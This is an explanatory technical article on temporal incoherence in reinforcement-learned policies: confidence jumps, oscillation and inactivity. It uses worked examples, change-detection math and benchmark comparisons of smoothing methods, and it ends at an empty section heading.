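# Temporal incoherence in reinforcement-learned policies: confidence jumps, oscillation and inactivity

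## What does temporal incoherence in a learned policy mean?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. The program tries things and receives a numerical reward, without being told which decision was right. Training makes the choices that led to more reward more likely. Temporal incoherence is a fault in how such a program's decisions follow one another. The program may jump from low confidence to near-certainty with no new information, switch back and forth between two choices, or keep doing nothing however strong the case for acting becomes. The fault shows only in the sequence, because each decision can look defensible by itself, and a total score may not reveal it.

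### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The program is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is the *environment*. Suppose the agent watches a noisy gauge. The readings jitter around 0.4 until the quantity it measures rises at some unknown moment, and then they jitter around 0.6. At each step the agent gets one reading and picks one of two *actions*, wait or act. Acting ends the *episode*, one complete run of the task. If the agent acts before the rise, it gets a *reward* of −1. After the rise, it loses a small fixed amount for every step it waits. Waiting before the rise and acting after it both earn zero.

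The *state* is whatever in the environment affects what happens next, which here is whether the rise has happened. The agent cannot see the state, only an *observation*, which here is the gauge reading. Many textbook problems assume that the observation reveals the state, but a noisy gauge reading doesn't.

Training aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

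$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example in which $\gamma = 0.99$ and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. For the gauge, it is simplest to set $\gamma = 1$, which makes the return the sum of the rewards.

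A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action or into probabilities over actions. For the gauge, the probability of acting at each step fully describes the policy. Many methods also train a *critic*, or Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the next best.

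*Confidence* is the probability that the policy gives to an action. A confidence of 0.9 often does not mean that the action has a 90% chance of being right. The softmax rule, a common way to turn value estimates into probabilities, makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp(\text{estimate}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a chosen "temperature". In an example from Murphy, estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 with $\tau = 1$ give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.05 raises the better action's probability to 0.98, even though the estimates are the same and the agent has learned nothing new.

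An agent can turn probabilities into an action either by *sampling*, so that an action with probability 0.6 comes up six times in ten, or by always taking the most probable action (the *greedy* or *argmax* choice). Keshari (2026) points out in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that these are two different policies unless nearly all the probability is on one action. The difference matters in practice because engineers commonly train a policy that samples and then deploy its deterministic version. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) study this practice in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*.

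How an agent picks actions from its policy's probabilities also matters for temporal incoherence. If the agent can choose again at every step and its probability of acting stays at 0.4, sampling makes neighbouring actions differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), while the greedy action never changes. If the probability instead rises gradually from 0.49 to 0.51, sampled behaviour barely changes, but the greedy action flips. A claim that a policy "oscillates" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the probabilities or the actions oscillate, and how the agent picked those actions.

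### Three patterns on one noisy signal

The grouping of three patterns under one heading comes from Subaharan (2026), in *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning*, who holds that a policy can earn high reward while showing any of them. ("Incoherence" has other technical meanings in recent papers: Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use it for the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency across repeated attempts rather than from consistent bias, and Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, for a policy that chooses without anticipating its own later choices.)

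An *abrupt confidence shift* is a large change in an action's probability between neighbouring steps when the situation has barely changed. *Oscillation* is repeated switching between actions, or across the decision boundary, that the situation does not call for. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) defines action oscillation as a well-trained agent picking different actions in consecutive steps though the states differ only slightly. *Degenerate inactivity* is staying passive whatever the evidence, as opposed to waiting with good reason.

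Here are ten invented gauge readings, with the rise at step 7, and the probability of acting that three faulty policies might give. For this comparison, nobody carries out the action, so every series runs to the end.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Abrupt confidence shift | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
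| Oscillation | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Degenerate inactivity | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first policy jumps from 0.10 to 0.91 at step 6, although the reading has only moved from 0.43 to 0.44. The oscillating policy crosses 0.5 four times before the rise happens. It has no memory, so it treats each reading as if it were the first, with even odds that the rise has already happened. The inactive policy stays near 0.05 throughout, even after the rise at step 7.

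### Why the series alone cannot settle it

Without the row of gauge readings, the table can't be used to judge any of the agents. A jump from 0.10 to 0.91 would be excellent if the gauge had just jumped to 0.8. Repeated switching would be right in a different task where the quantity behind the gauge kept rising and falling and the agent had to follow it. A flat line at 0.05 would be right in an episode where that quantity never rises.

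We need a measure of how much the evidence has changed, and for a problem like the gauge, quickest change detection provides one. This branch of statistics studies how to detect a change in a stream of noisy data as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces its origins to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Shewhart's early scheme raised an alarm at the first observation outside preset limits. It was easy to run but used only the latest observation, so it could be very slow to detect small changes. Later methods accumulate evidence across observations.

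The Bayesian version keeps a running probability $p_n$ that the change has already happened, given all the readings up to step $n$. Each update has two parts. Suppose that the rise has a fixed chance $\rho$ of arriving at any given step. Then, before looking at the new reading, one allows for the possibility that the rise has come in the meantime:

$$\tilde{p} = p_{n-1} + (1 - p_{n-1})\rho$$

Next one weighs in the new reading $x$ through the likelihood ratio $L(x)$, which is how many times more probable that reading is after the rise than before it:

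$$p_n = \frac{\tilde{p}\,L(x)}{\tilde{p}\,L(x) + (1 - \tilde{p})}$$

If the gauge's noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading of 0.5 has $L = 1$ and is no evidence either way. A reading of 0.6 has $L \approx 7.4$, and a reading of 0.4 counts just as heavily in the other direction. Take $\rho = 0.02$ and look at step 7. The probability stood at 0.013; allowing for a rise in the meantime lifts it to 0.032; the reading of 0.62, with $L \approx 11$, takes it to 0.27. Over all ten steps, starting from 0.02, the probability of a rise runs

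0.00, 0.03, 0.01, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01, 0.27, 0.71, 0.97, 1.00.

In the 1960s Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to wait until $p_n$ reaches a threshold and then act. His proof covers the case where the chance of a change is the same at every step and the loss is the probability of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty per step of delay. The rewards in the gauge task are this loss with the sign reversed, so the same rule also earns the highest expected return. The threshold depends on the delay penalty. If the threshold is 0.95, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, and the agent acts at step 9.

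The action probabilities of that optimal policy are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. It is passive for eight steps and then makes the largest jump a probability can make. Anyone who judged it by the shape of this series would find two of the three faults, inactivity and a confidence jump.

The calculation also clarifies what it means to say that "the situation has barely changed". Between steps 8 and 9 the reading moves only from 0.59 to 0.63, yet the probability of a rise goes from 0.71 to 0.97. Between steps 3 and 4 the reading moves three times as far, from 0.41 to 0.54, but the probability only goes from 0.01 to 0.06. A definition that compares neighbouring states, like that of Chen and colleagues, works well where the agent can see the state. Where it can't, the definition should compare the accumulated evidence rather than neighbouring readings.

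By that test, the three policies in the table are at fault. The abrupt one jumps at step 6, when the probability of a rise has just gone *down* slightly. The oscillating one makes its first four crossings while that probability never exceeds 0.06. The inactive one still gives acting a probability of 0.05 at step 10, when the rise is almost certain. Up to step 8, the inactive policy and the optimal rule both wait, so if the episode had stopped there, an observer could not have told them apart. Distinguishing them requires showing the policy strong evidence and seeing whether it responds. This tests its *responsiveness*, which is how far a policy's decisions change when the relevant evidence changes.

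A policy can fit the evidence without its confidence rising gradually. Subaharan takes the slow build-up of evidence in biological decision-making as a model for how a policy's confidence should evolve. There may be good reasons to want that, for instance if a person supervising the agent would like some warning, but it is an extra preference, and in the gauge task it reduces the reward. An agent that sampled its action with probability $p_n$ would have a 27% chance of acting at step 7, when a false alarm is still much more likely than a real rise. The threshold rule does better because its probability of acting stays still and then jumps.

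This standard is rarely available, because computing $p_n$ requires knowing how the readings behave before and after the rise and how often rises occur. In the general version, the agent keeps a probability for every possible hidden state (a *belief state*) and acts optimally on it, which Murphy describes as "wildly intractable". Practical agents instead use the last few observations or a network with some memory, and evaluators mostly use measures of jumps and switches that don't account for the evidence.

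### Within an episode, across training, across runs

All of this concerns a single trained policy with frozen parameters during one episode. Researchers also study two other kinds of instability, and the terms overlap enough to cause confusion.

The first arises during training. Each update adjusts the network using a small batch of experience, which also changes its outputs for states outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls these unintended changes churn, and *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) uses the word for how quickly the preferred action changes from update to update. Churn is a difference between two versions of a policy in the same state, so it stops when training stops. The gauge agent may still flip at every reading after that, because temporal incoherence occurs within one version of a policy, between neighbouring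 steps. Training also involves deliberate exploration, in which the agent takes actions that it does not currently rate best in order to learn about them. This can produce a lot of dithering, but Chen and colleagues distinguish it from the oscillation they study, which persists when the agent is only carrying out what it has learned.

Two policies trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds may also behave quite differently. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on policies that can abstain from acting, cautions that a single training run may not represent what a given reward objective produces. This variation between runs is not temporal incoherence, but it limits what anyone can conclude about it. If one trained policy oscillates, researchers need several runs to tell whether the training method tends to produce oscillation.

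*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures of variation over training time, between runs, and between repeated episodes of a fixed policy. The measure for repeated episodes, which sounds closest to temporal incoherence, is based on how widely the episodes' returns spread. A policy that flipped back and forth in the same way in every episode, and earned the same return each time, would be perfectly reliable by this measure.

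## How can a policy earn high reward while its actions keep changing?

A policy can switch actions at every step and lose nothing by it. The return only adds up rewards, and the reward at a step usually depends on the current state and the current action:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The previous action, $a_{t-1}$, does not appear in the reward. Switching can therefore change the total reward only if it takes the agent to states with different rewards, or if the designer adds a penalty, for instance by subtracting $c$ whenever $a_t \neq a_{t-1}$. If there is no penalty and switching does not lead to worse states, training does not favor policies that switch less.

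### Sixty free choices

In a hypothetical episode of 100 steps with $\gamma = 1$, a policy moves left or right at each step. A good move earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. Only left is good in the first twenty steps and the last twenty. In the sixty steps between, both moves are good and lead to the same state.

One policy plays left at every step and earns 100 without ever switching. Another alternates between right and left through the sixty free steps, starting with right, and plays left everywhere else. It also earns 100, but it switches at 60 of the 99 places where a switch is possible, which gives an action oscillation ratio of 0.61. Their returns would still be equal with discounting, because both policies earn the same reward at every step.

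With a penalty of 0.01 for each switch, the alternating policy's reward drops to 99.4. This gives the steady policy an advantage in training, but variation between training runs can easily hide a difference of 0.6 in 100.

The two moves don't have to be exactly equal for this to work. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best possible policy earns from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ first and playing perfectly afterwards. The return that a policy $\pi$ loses against the best one, $\pi^*$, is then

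$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. In words, the loss is the sum, over the steps, of how much worse the chosen action was than the best one. If right were worse by 0.001 in the sixty middle steps, the alternating policy would choose it thirty times and lose 0.03.

A penalty on effort is also different from a penalty on switching. In Pendulum, a standard test task in which the agent swings a pendulum upright and balances it, the reward at each step includes a penalty of 0.001 times the square of the torque. An agent that flips between full torque in opposite directions (±2) loses 0.8 to this penalty over a 200-step episode, the same as if it held full torque in one direction. That loss is small compared with the scores of good agents, which are around −150.

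Chen and colleagues give two examples of switching that could apparently be removed without losing reward. A well-performing Pong agent shakes its bat up and down for no purpose, and a simulated car keeps alternating between lane changes and speed changes. They also prove that any policy can be given the option to repeat its last action in a way that makes it switch no more often and earn at least as much reward. But a policy that never uses this option is unchanged and still meets both conditions, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given agent has any unnecessary switching.

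### Equal returns on simulated benchmarks

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, compared training with and without CAPS, an extra penalty on differences between the actions for neighbouring or similar states. They used four simulated tasks with continuous actions, such as motor torques, and four standard training algorithms (DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO). In each case they trained eleven agents on the ordinary objective and eleven with CAPS. Each cell below gives the mean return without and with CAPS, then the smoothness score Sm, multiplied by 1,000, in brackets. Lower Sm means smoother actions.

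| Algorithm | Pendulum | LunarLander | Reacher | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −145.56 → −188.16 (47.6 → 7.09) | 217.04 → 181.98 (34.9 → 16.7) | −4.26 → −5.03 (4.56 → 3.69) | 225.23 → 253.30 (2.73 → 1.31) |
| SAC | −139.86 → −165.79 (9.32 → 4.93) | 277.62 → 281.94 (8.14 → 7.62) | −5.96 → −6.25 (5.99 → 5.00) | 3366.07 → 4209.08 (6.53 → 6.11) |
| TD3 | −152.71 → −172.82 (43.9 → 5.92) | 271.06 → 270.32 (37.9 → 16.7) | −6.52 → −6.34 (5.70 → 4.63) | 3087.86 → 3871.68 (9.09 → 7.89) |
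| PPO | −668.60 → −590.35 (9.29 → 8.09) | 169.08 → 140.71 (11.4 → 10.0) | −4.37 → −4.69 (4.49 → 3.38) | 3734.58 → 4256.93 (6.09 → 1.60) |

The clearest case is TD3 on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. With CAPS, Sm fell from 37.9 to 16.7, while the return went from 271.06 to 270.32, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs (17 points without CAPS and 26 with it). SAC and TD3 trained without CAPS also reached similar returns on LunarLander, 277.62 and 271.06, but Sm was 8.14 for SAC and 37.9 for TD3.

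Over the whole table, Sm fell in all sixteen comparisons, while the mean return rose in seven and fell in nine.

On Pendulum, smoothing TD3 with CAPS lowered its return by about 20 points (−152.71 to −172.82), which is more than the spread between runs. Mysore and colleagues attribute the loss to agents that take longer to reach the goal. CAPS penalises every change of action, including useful ones, so the loss doesn't show that rapid switching had raised the return. SAC without CAPS had a higher return than TD3 (−139.86) and was much smoother (an Sm of 9.32 against 43.9), so TD3's switching wasn't necessary for its score.

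A recent rerun supports this. In *DAMPER*, Ko, Goo and Hong (2026) trained TD3 with and without CAPS on six tasks, with five seeds each. On Pendulum, the return barely changed, from −157.6 to −159.4, while their oscillation score fell from 2.308 to 0.454. (They scale the score differently, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table.) On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the mean return fell from 3604 to 2928 and the spread between seeds grew from 150 to 1025. How much return is lost to smoothing evidently depends on the task and the implementation.

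A policy can also act smoothly and still perform very poorly. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, one variant of their own smoothing method lowered the Hopper score to 0.053, the smoothest of the variants they compared, but the return fell to 317.

Two further studies found that policies can behave differently and perform equally well. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), a simulated swimmer with fourteen joints reached a return of around 200 with or without smoothing, but the unsmoothed policy's actions generally contained higher frequencies. *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) added adaptive penalties for shaking and spinning to the reward of agents in 3D games. Both behaviours became much rarer, and performance stayed the same.

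### A humanoid trained without smoothness terms

The largest recent comparison is in *Athena-WBC*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained controllers at XPENG Robotics to make a full-size, 80 kg humanoid robot follow recorded human movements, using 55,482 clips. The reward at each step is the sum of four parts. The first rewards accurate imitation, and the second penalises violations of physical limits, such as excessive torque or slipping feet. The third, the effort part, penalises large torques and fast or accelerating joints. The fourth, the temporal part, penalises rapid changes in actions and torques. The comparison controller, SONIC-Base, trained on all four parts, and another version trained on only the first two.

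The controller tracked better without the effort and temporal terms. An episode counts as a success if the errors in the robot's height, heading and body positions stay below fixed limits throughout the clip. On held-out clips from AMASS, a public motion-capture collection, the success rate rose from 98.18% to 99.46%. On a harder set of 227 clips, it rose from 91.81% to 95.33%. The figures average three training seeds, with five attempts at each clip.

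The actions also became much rougher. The average squared change in action from step to step rose from 0.54 to 1.46, and the share of action energy at high frequencies (8–25 Hz) rose from 0.009 to 0.063. This share was higher than SONIC-Base's on 4309 of the 4319 clips that Jiang and colleagues compared, so a few difficult movements do not explain the increase. Random sampling does not explain it either, because the evaluation always used the policy's mean action.

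The comparison is limited because the second version dropped the effort penalties along with the smoothness penalties, so it doesn't show how much of the roughness came from removing each. The quantitative results also come only from simulation. Jiang and colleagues report tracking scores rather than returns. Tracking scores are the better measure here because the two controllers maximised different rewards, and the rougher controller tracked better.

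The roughness doesn't seem to account for most of the improvement in success rate on the easier AMASS clips. Another version also trained without the effort and temporal rewards, but had a smoothing penalty outside the reward. Its high-frequency share was 0.007, slightly below SONIC-Base's, and its success rates were 98.95% on the AMASS clips and 93.39% on the harder set. It kept about 60% of the improvement on AMASS and 45% on the harder set without the additional high-frequency motion. The rest of the improvement might have needed rapid changes of action, or the smoothing penalty might have suppressed some useful movements along with the useless ones.

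### Is jitter a sign of a bad agent?

People often call rapid switching of this kind jitter, and it makes an agent look stupid. When DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent for Atari games, played Breakout, it would twitch its paddle back and forth while the ball was far away.

There is a good argument against reading much into constantly changing actions. Our intuition that they signal a problem comes from animals. An animal that trembles all the time is probably sick or hurt, because every movement uses energy that it must replace and a violent movement can injure it. A typical simulated agent has no such limits on its movement, and it has no special resting action. A person playing a game can take their hands off the buttons, relax and think about what to do next. For an agent with fifteen possible actions, "do nothing" is just one more entry in the list, and the network does the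 same amount of computation whichever entry it picks, so even an agent with no reason to move has no particular reason to stay still.

More speculatively, jitter might help. If a battery doesn't fit, most people wiggle it before reasoning about it because wiggling takes little effort, and for the agent every action is just as easy. An agent that is unsure where the ball is might also benefit from keeping the paddle moving.

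The reply is that flipping between actions is a sign of unstable value estimates. If the situation has barely changed, the values of the actions should barely change, and an agent with good estimates would rank them the same way. An agent that goes left, then right, then left because one pixel changed shade is responding to something irrelevant. Flipping may also interfere with learning, because the more things an agent does in an episode, the harder it is to work out which of them led to the reward.

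I think the size of the error decides how much force this reply has.

Suppose that left is worth $\Delta$ more than right at two neighbouring steps, but the agent flips to right at one of them because it estimates right to be better. The errors in its two estimates must add up to at least $\Delta$, so at least one estimate is off by $\Delta/2$ or more. When $\Delta$ is 0.001, the flip implies an error of at least only 0.0005, so the estimates may still be excellent, but when $\Delta$ is a tenth of the whole return, the flip implies a serious error. When the two actions are tied, arbitrarily small errors can make the agent flip at every step.

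If jitter is harmless, it should vanish in states where the choice of action matters. Jitter in those states can't be explained by the actions being about equally good. Steadiness there is weaker evidence, because moderate errors in the value estimates also flip the choice only when actions are nearly tied, so a steady agent might still have mediocre estimates.

In informal observation, game-playing agents often seem to steady themselves as the ball approaches or a pursuer closes in, which supports the view that the changes are harmless. There is less systematic evidence. In the nearest thing to a test, *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020), the researchers replaced trained policies' chosen actions in randomly selected states with a default, usually "repeat the previous action". They recorded which runs still reached a set reward and used this to rank the states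 by how much the policy's own choice mattered. They then built simplified policies that made their own choices only in the top-ranked states and used the default elsewhere. These often took the default action in 90% of states and earned a similar or slightly lower reward. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the choices mattered most when the pole was close to falling.

That is close to the invented example with sixty free steps, because repeating the last action loses little reward in most states. But the prediction is about how often the original policies switch actions in important and unimportant states, which Pouget and colleagues did not count.

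Other results pull in different directions:

- *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* covers changes between successive versions of a policy rather than within an episode. The preferred action changed more often where action gaps were small, and a training method that widens the gaps reduced the changes, as the harmless view would suggest. Yet most changes were not between equivalent actions, and about 5% of states still changed their preferred action at each update after performance had settled.
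- Mysore and colleagues built a noiseless toy task, in which the agent tracks a moving goal and every step has exactly one best action. Their agents still oscillated, by reacting too strongly to small distances. Exact ties cannot explain this, although small misses near the goal may have cost little.
- In *CARL* (2025), which deals with language-model agents, resampling the action made almost no difference to the outcome in over half of the states, while about 10% of states were highly critical. The agents' choices were more random in the critical states, which seems to contradict the prediction. But the measure of criticality is the variation in outcome when the agent samples its action again, and an agent that always picks the same action there will show none. Some of the correlation is therefore built in.

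High-frequency motion increased on nearly every humanoid clip, so demanding movements were not exempt. But totals for whole clips can't show whether the controller's actions were steadier at the moments when a wrong one would have made the robot fall. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would try each available action from many states along a policy's path, measure the difference in return, and compare switching rates between states with large and small differences.

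### What an average return leaves out

The usual way of reporting results makes all this hard to see. Researchers add up the rewards in each episode, then average over episodes and then over training runs. Adding up the rewards already discards the order of the actions. Including a standard deviation doesn't help, because the two policies from the invented example would both appear in a results table as 100 ± 0.

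Chen and colleagues blame this practice for the neglect of action oscillation. It affects how agents are chosen as well as how they are described, because an engineer who trains several agents and keeps the one with the highest return ignores how often each one switches actions. Among the humanoid controllers, the one without smoothness terms had the highest success rate on both held-out sets, but Jiang and colleagues consider it unfit for deployment because of its high-frequency actions.

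## What makes actions and confidence flip from one step to the next?

A greedy agent changes its action when its ranking of the actions changes. If two actions have nearly the same value, a small disturbance, such as a critic error, observation noise or a delay, can swap them. Some large jumps instead occur because the optimal policy for certain tasks uses only extreme actions.

### Two actions with nearly equal values

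Suppose that going left is worth 0.50 and going right 0.49, so the action gap is 0.01. The critic's two estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The error in their difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.028 (0.02 × √2), so right looks better than left about 36% of the time.

The agent flips between actions only if the critic's errors vary from one state to the next. If the critic overrated going right by the same amount in every state, a greedy agent would always go right. Errors that raise or lower both estimates equally don't affect the choice. If the errors were independent at every step, consecutive actions would differ 46% of the time (2 × 0.36 × 0.64). The real rate should be lower, because a neural network tends to give similar estimates for similar states.

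Confidence can swing in the same way. With two actions, the softmax rule gives left a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\tau}}$$

where $d$ is the estimated value of left minus that of right, and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, moving $d$ from +0.01 to −0.01 moves the confidence in left from 0.73 to 0.27. The size of the swing depends heavily on the temperature:

| Temperature | Confidence in left as $d$ goes from +0.01 to −0.01 | Chance that two sampled actions differ while $d$ stays at +0.01 |
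|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 → 0.48 | 50% |

The table also shows the effect of an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions, which some algorithms, including SAC, use to keep the agent exploring. If the agent maximises expected value plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of its choice, the best probabilities follow the softmax rule with a temperature of $\alpha$. A larger bonus therefore makes confidence shift less abruptly but makes sampled actions switch more often. Deploying the greedy version removes the switching caused by sampling, but the action still flips when a different action becomes the highest-valued one.

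### Shorter time steps shrink the gap

An agent trained with a method that learns a critic may do worse when it decides fifty times a second than when it decides ten times a second, even though it could match the slower agent by repeating each action five times. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that the action gap shrinks in proportion to the time step.

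Suppose the agent holds each action for a time $\delta t$. It earns reward at a rate $r(s,a)$, and the state changes at a rate $F(s,a)$. Let $V$ be the return from following the policy afterwards. Then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta t + \gamma^{\delta t}\, V\big(s + F(s,a)\,\delta t\big)$$

For a small $\delta t$ and a smooth $V$, the difference between two actions is approximately

$$Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2) \approx \delta t\,\Big[r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2) + \nabla V(s)\cdot\big(F(s,a_1) - F(s,a_2)\big)\Big]$$

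The terms in the square brackets don't depend on the length of the step, so halving the step halves the gap. The rest of $Q$, the return from the remainder of the episode, is the same for every action and does not shrink. As the step gets shorter, the critic therefore has to estimate a smaller and smaller difference between two large numbers.

Take a case in which the better action gains 1 unit of return for every second that the agent holds it, and let the critic's errors keep their standard deviation of 0.02:

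| Decisions per second | Action gap | Wrong action looks better | Return lost per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 36% | 0.36 |
| 1000 | 0.001 | 49% | 0.49 |

As the steps get shorter, each wrong choice loses less reward, but the agent makes more of them. At 1,000 decisions a second, the agent chooses between the two actions almost at random and loses almost half of the better action's advantage. The flips are harmless only if the advantage per second is also small.

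Rapid flipping may have little effect on the motion, however. Tallec and colleagues also prove that as the time steps shrink, an agent that takes a random action with some fixed probability at each step approaches the path of one that continuously applies the average of those actions. A motor that alternates between full power left and full power right a thousand times a second barely moves. The match is imperfect at any real decision rate, and *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how the resulting bias depends on the sampling frequency.

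One remedy is to learn the *rescaled advantage*, $(Q - V)/\delta t$, which keeps its size as the steps shrink. Leemon Baird proposed this in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues adapted it to deep networks. This remedy doesn't carry over directly to agents that learn the whole distribution of possible returns. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the step becomes a hundred times shorter, the difference in average return shrinks a hundredfold, but the distance between the two return distributions may shrink only tenfold. Dividing everything by the step length would restore the difference in averages but make the random spread ten times larger. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) investigates the conditions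 under which learning guarantees would survive more frequent decisions, and *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) aims to develop a critic that keeps the right scale and can still learn from ordinary recorded steps.

Short steps also make it harder to work out which action earned a reward. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) describes this difficulty for an agent that controls a rocket-type combustor. If the agent looks 10 time units ahead, it makes 100 decisions in that window at an interval of 0.1, and 1,000 at an interval of 0.01.

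Many game-playing agents skip frames, choosing an action once every few frames and holding it in between, which lengthens the time step. Holding each action for four frames makes the gap roughly four times as large and limits the agent to one switch every four frames, but it also makes the agent slower to react. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), agents in all three scenarios stayed further from their targets on average as the decision interval grew. Slower reactions may not be the only reason, because longer intervals also made that method's value estimates less accurate.

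### Continuous actions and flat peaks

For a continuous action, such as a torque, the actions closest in value to the best one usually lie right beside it, so there is no separate runner-up. How much the action changes from one step to the next depends on how sharply $Q$ falls away around its peak. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the *actor*, to output the action with the highest critic estimate. In *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) work out how far this best action, $a^*(s)$, moves when the state changes.

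At the peak, the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action is zero:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\big(s, a^*(s)\big) = 0$$

This holds at neighbouring states too, so the left-hand side doesn't change as $s$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $s$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial s\,\partial a} + \frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a^2}\,\frac{da^*}{ds} = 0$$

and therefore

$$\frac{da^*}{ds} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial s\,\partial a}$$

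The first factor, the inverse of the curvature, is large when the peak is flat. The second, the mixed derivative, is the rate at which the slope changes as the state changes. With several state and action dimensions, both become matrices. If the size of the mixed derivative never exceeds $M$ and the downward curvature is always at least $\mu$, the best action moves by at most $M/\mu$ times the change in state.

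A quadratic critic makes this concrete:

$$Q(s,a) = s\,a - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu a^2, \qquad -1 \le a \le 1$$

The slope is $s - \mu a$, so the best action is $s/\mu$ when that is within the limits. The mixed derivative is 1. With $\mu = 2$, a change of 0.01 in the state moves the best action by 0.005. With $\mu = 0.02$, it moves the best action by 0.5, a quarter of the whole range, and any state beyond ±0.02 puts the best action at a limit. An error of 0.01 in the critic's slope moves the action by the same amount as that change in state. At the flat peak, where $\mu = 0.02$, this lowers the return by only 0.0025, so the training signal to correct the error is weak.

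The derivation is consistent with the time-step argument. Suppose the action affects the motion linearly and the effort penalty is $\kappa a^2/2$ per second. In a short step, the curvature of $Q$ is then about $\kappa\,\delta t$ in size, and the mixed derivative is also proportional to $\delta t$. The step length cancels in their ratio, so the correct policy is no more sensitive at 1,000 decisions per second than at 10. But an error in the critic's slope doesn't have to shrink with the step, and the flatter peak magnifies its effect on the action. With 100 times as many decisions per second, the same slope error can move the action 100 times as far.

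The formula applies only where the critic has a peak inside the allowed range, with downward curvature in every direction. Lee and colleagues found that critics trained with ordinary TD3 had that curvature in only 14–47% of the states the agents visited on five of six tasks, and in 100% on Reacher. They therefore present $M/\mu$ as a motivation for their training method rather than a guarantee. In the other states, the critic may have a saddle, or its highest value may lie at the edge of the range. It may also have two separate peaks. A car with an obstacle straight ahead can steer round it on either side, and the best steering angle may jump from left to right when the obstacle moves by a centimetre. That jump can be correct, but the formula can't predict it because the formula describes only small movements of a single peak.

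Lee and colleagues also counted how often the critic's slope pointed in roughly opposite directions at neighbouring steps. It reversed at 25% of steps on Pendulum, 36% on Ant and under 2% on Reacher. These reversals are weaker evidence of a bad critic than they appear, because the slope at a true peak is zero, so a tiny error can reverse its sign. The growth of the mixed derivative is more worrying. On LunarLander, its largest value rose from 273 after 100,000 training steps to 1,105 after 500,000, so longer training made the critic more volatile.

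### When the best action is an extreme one

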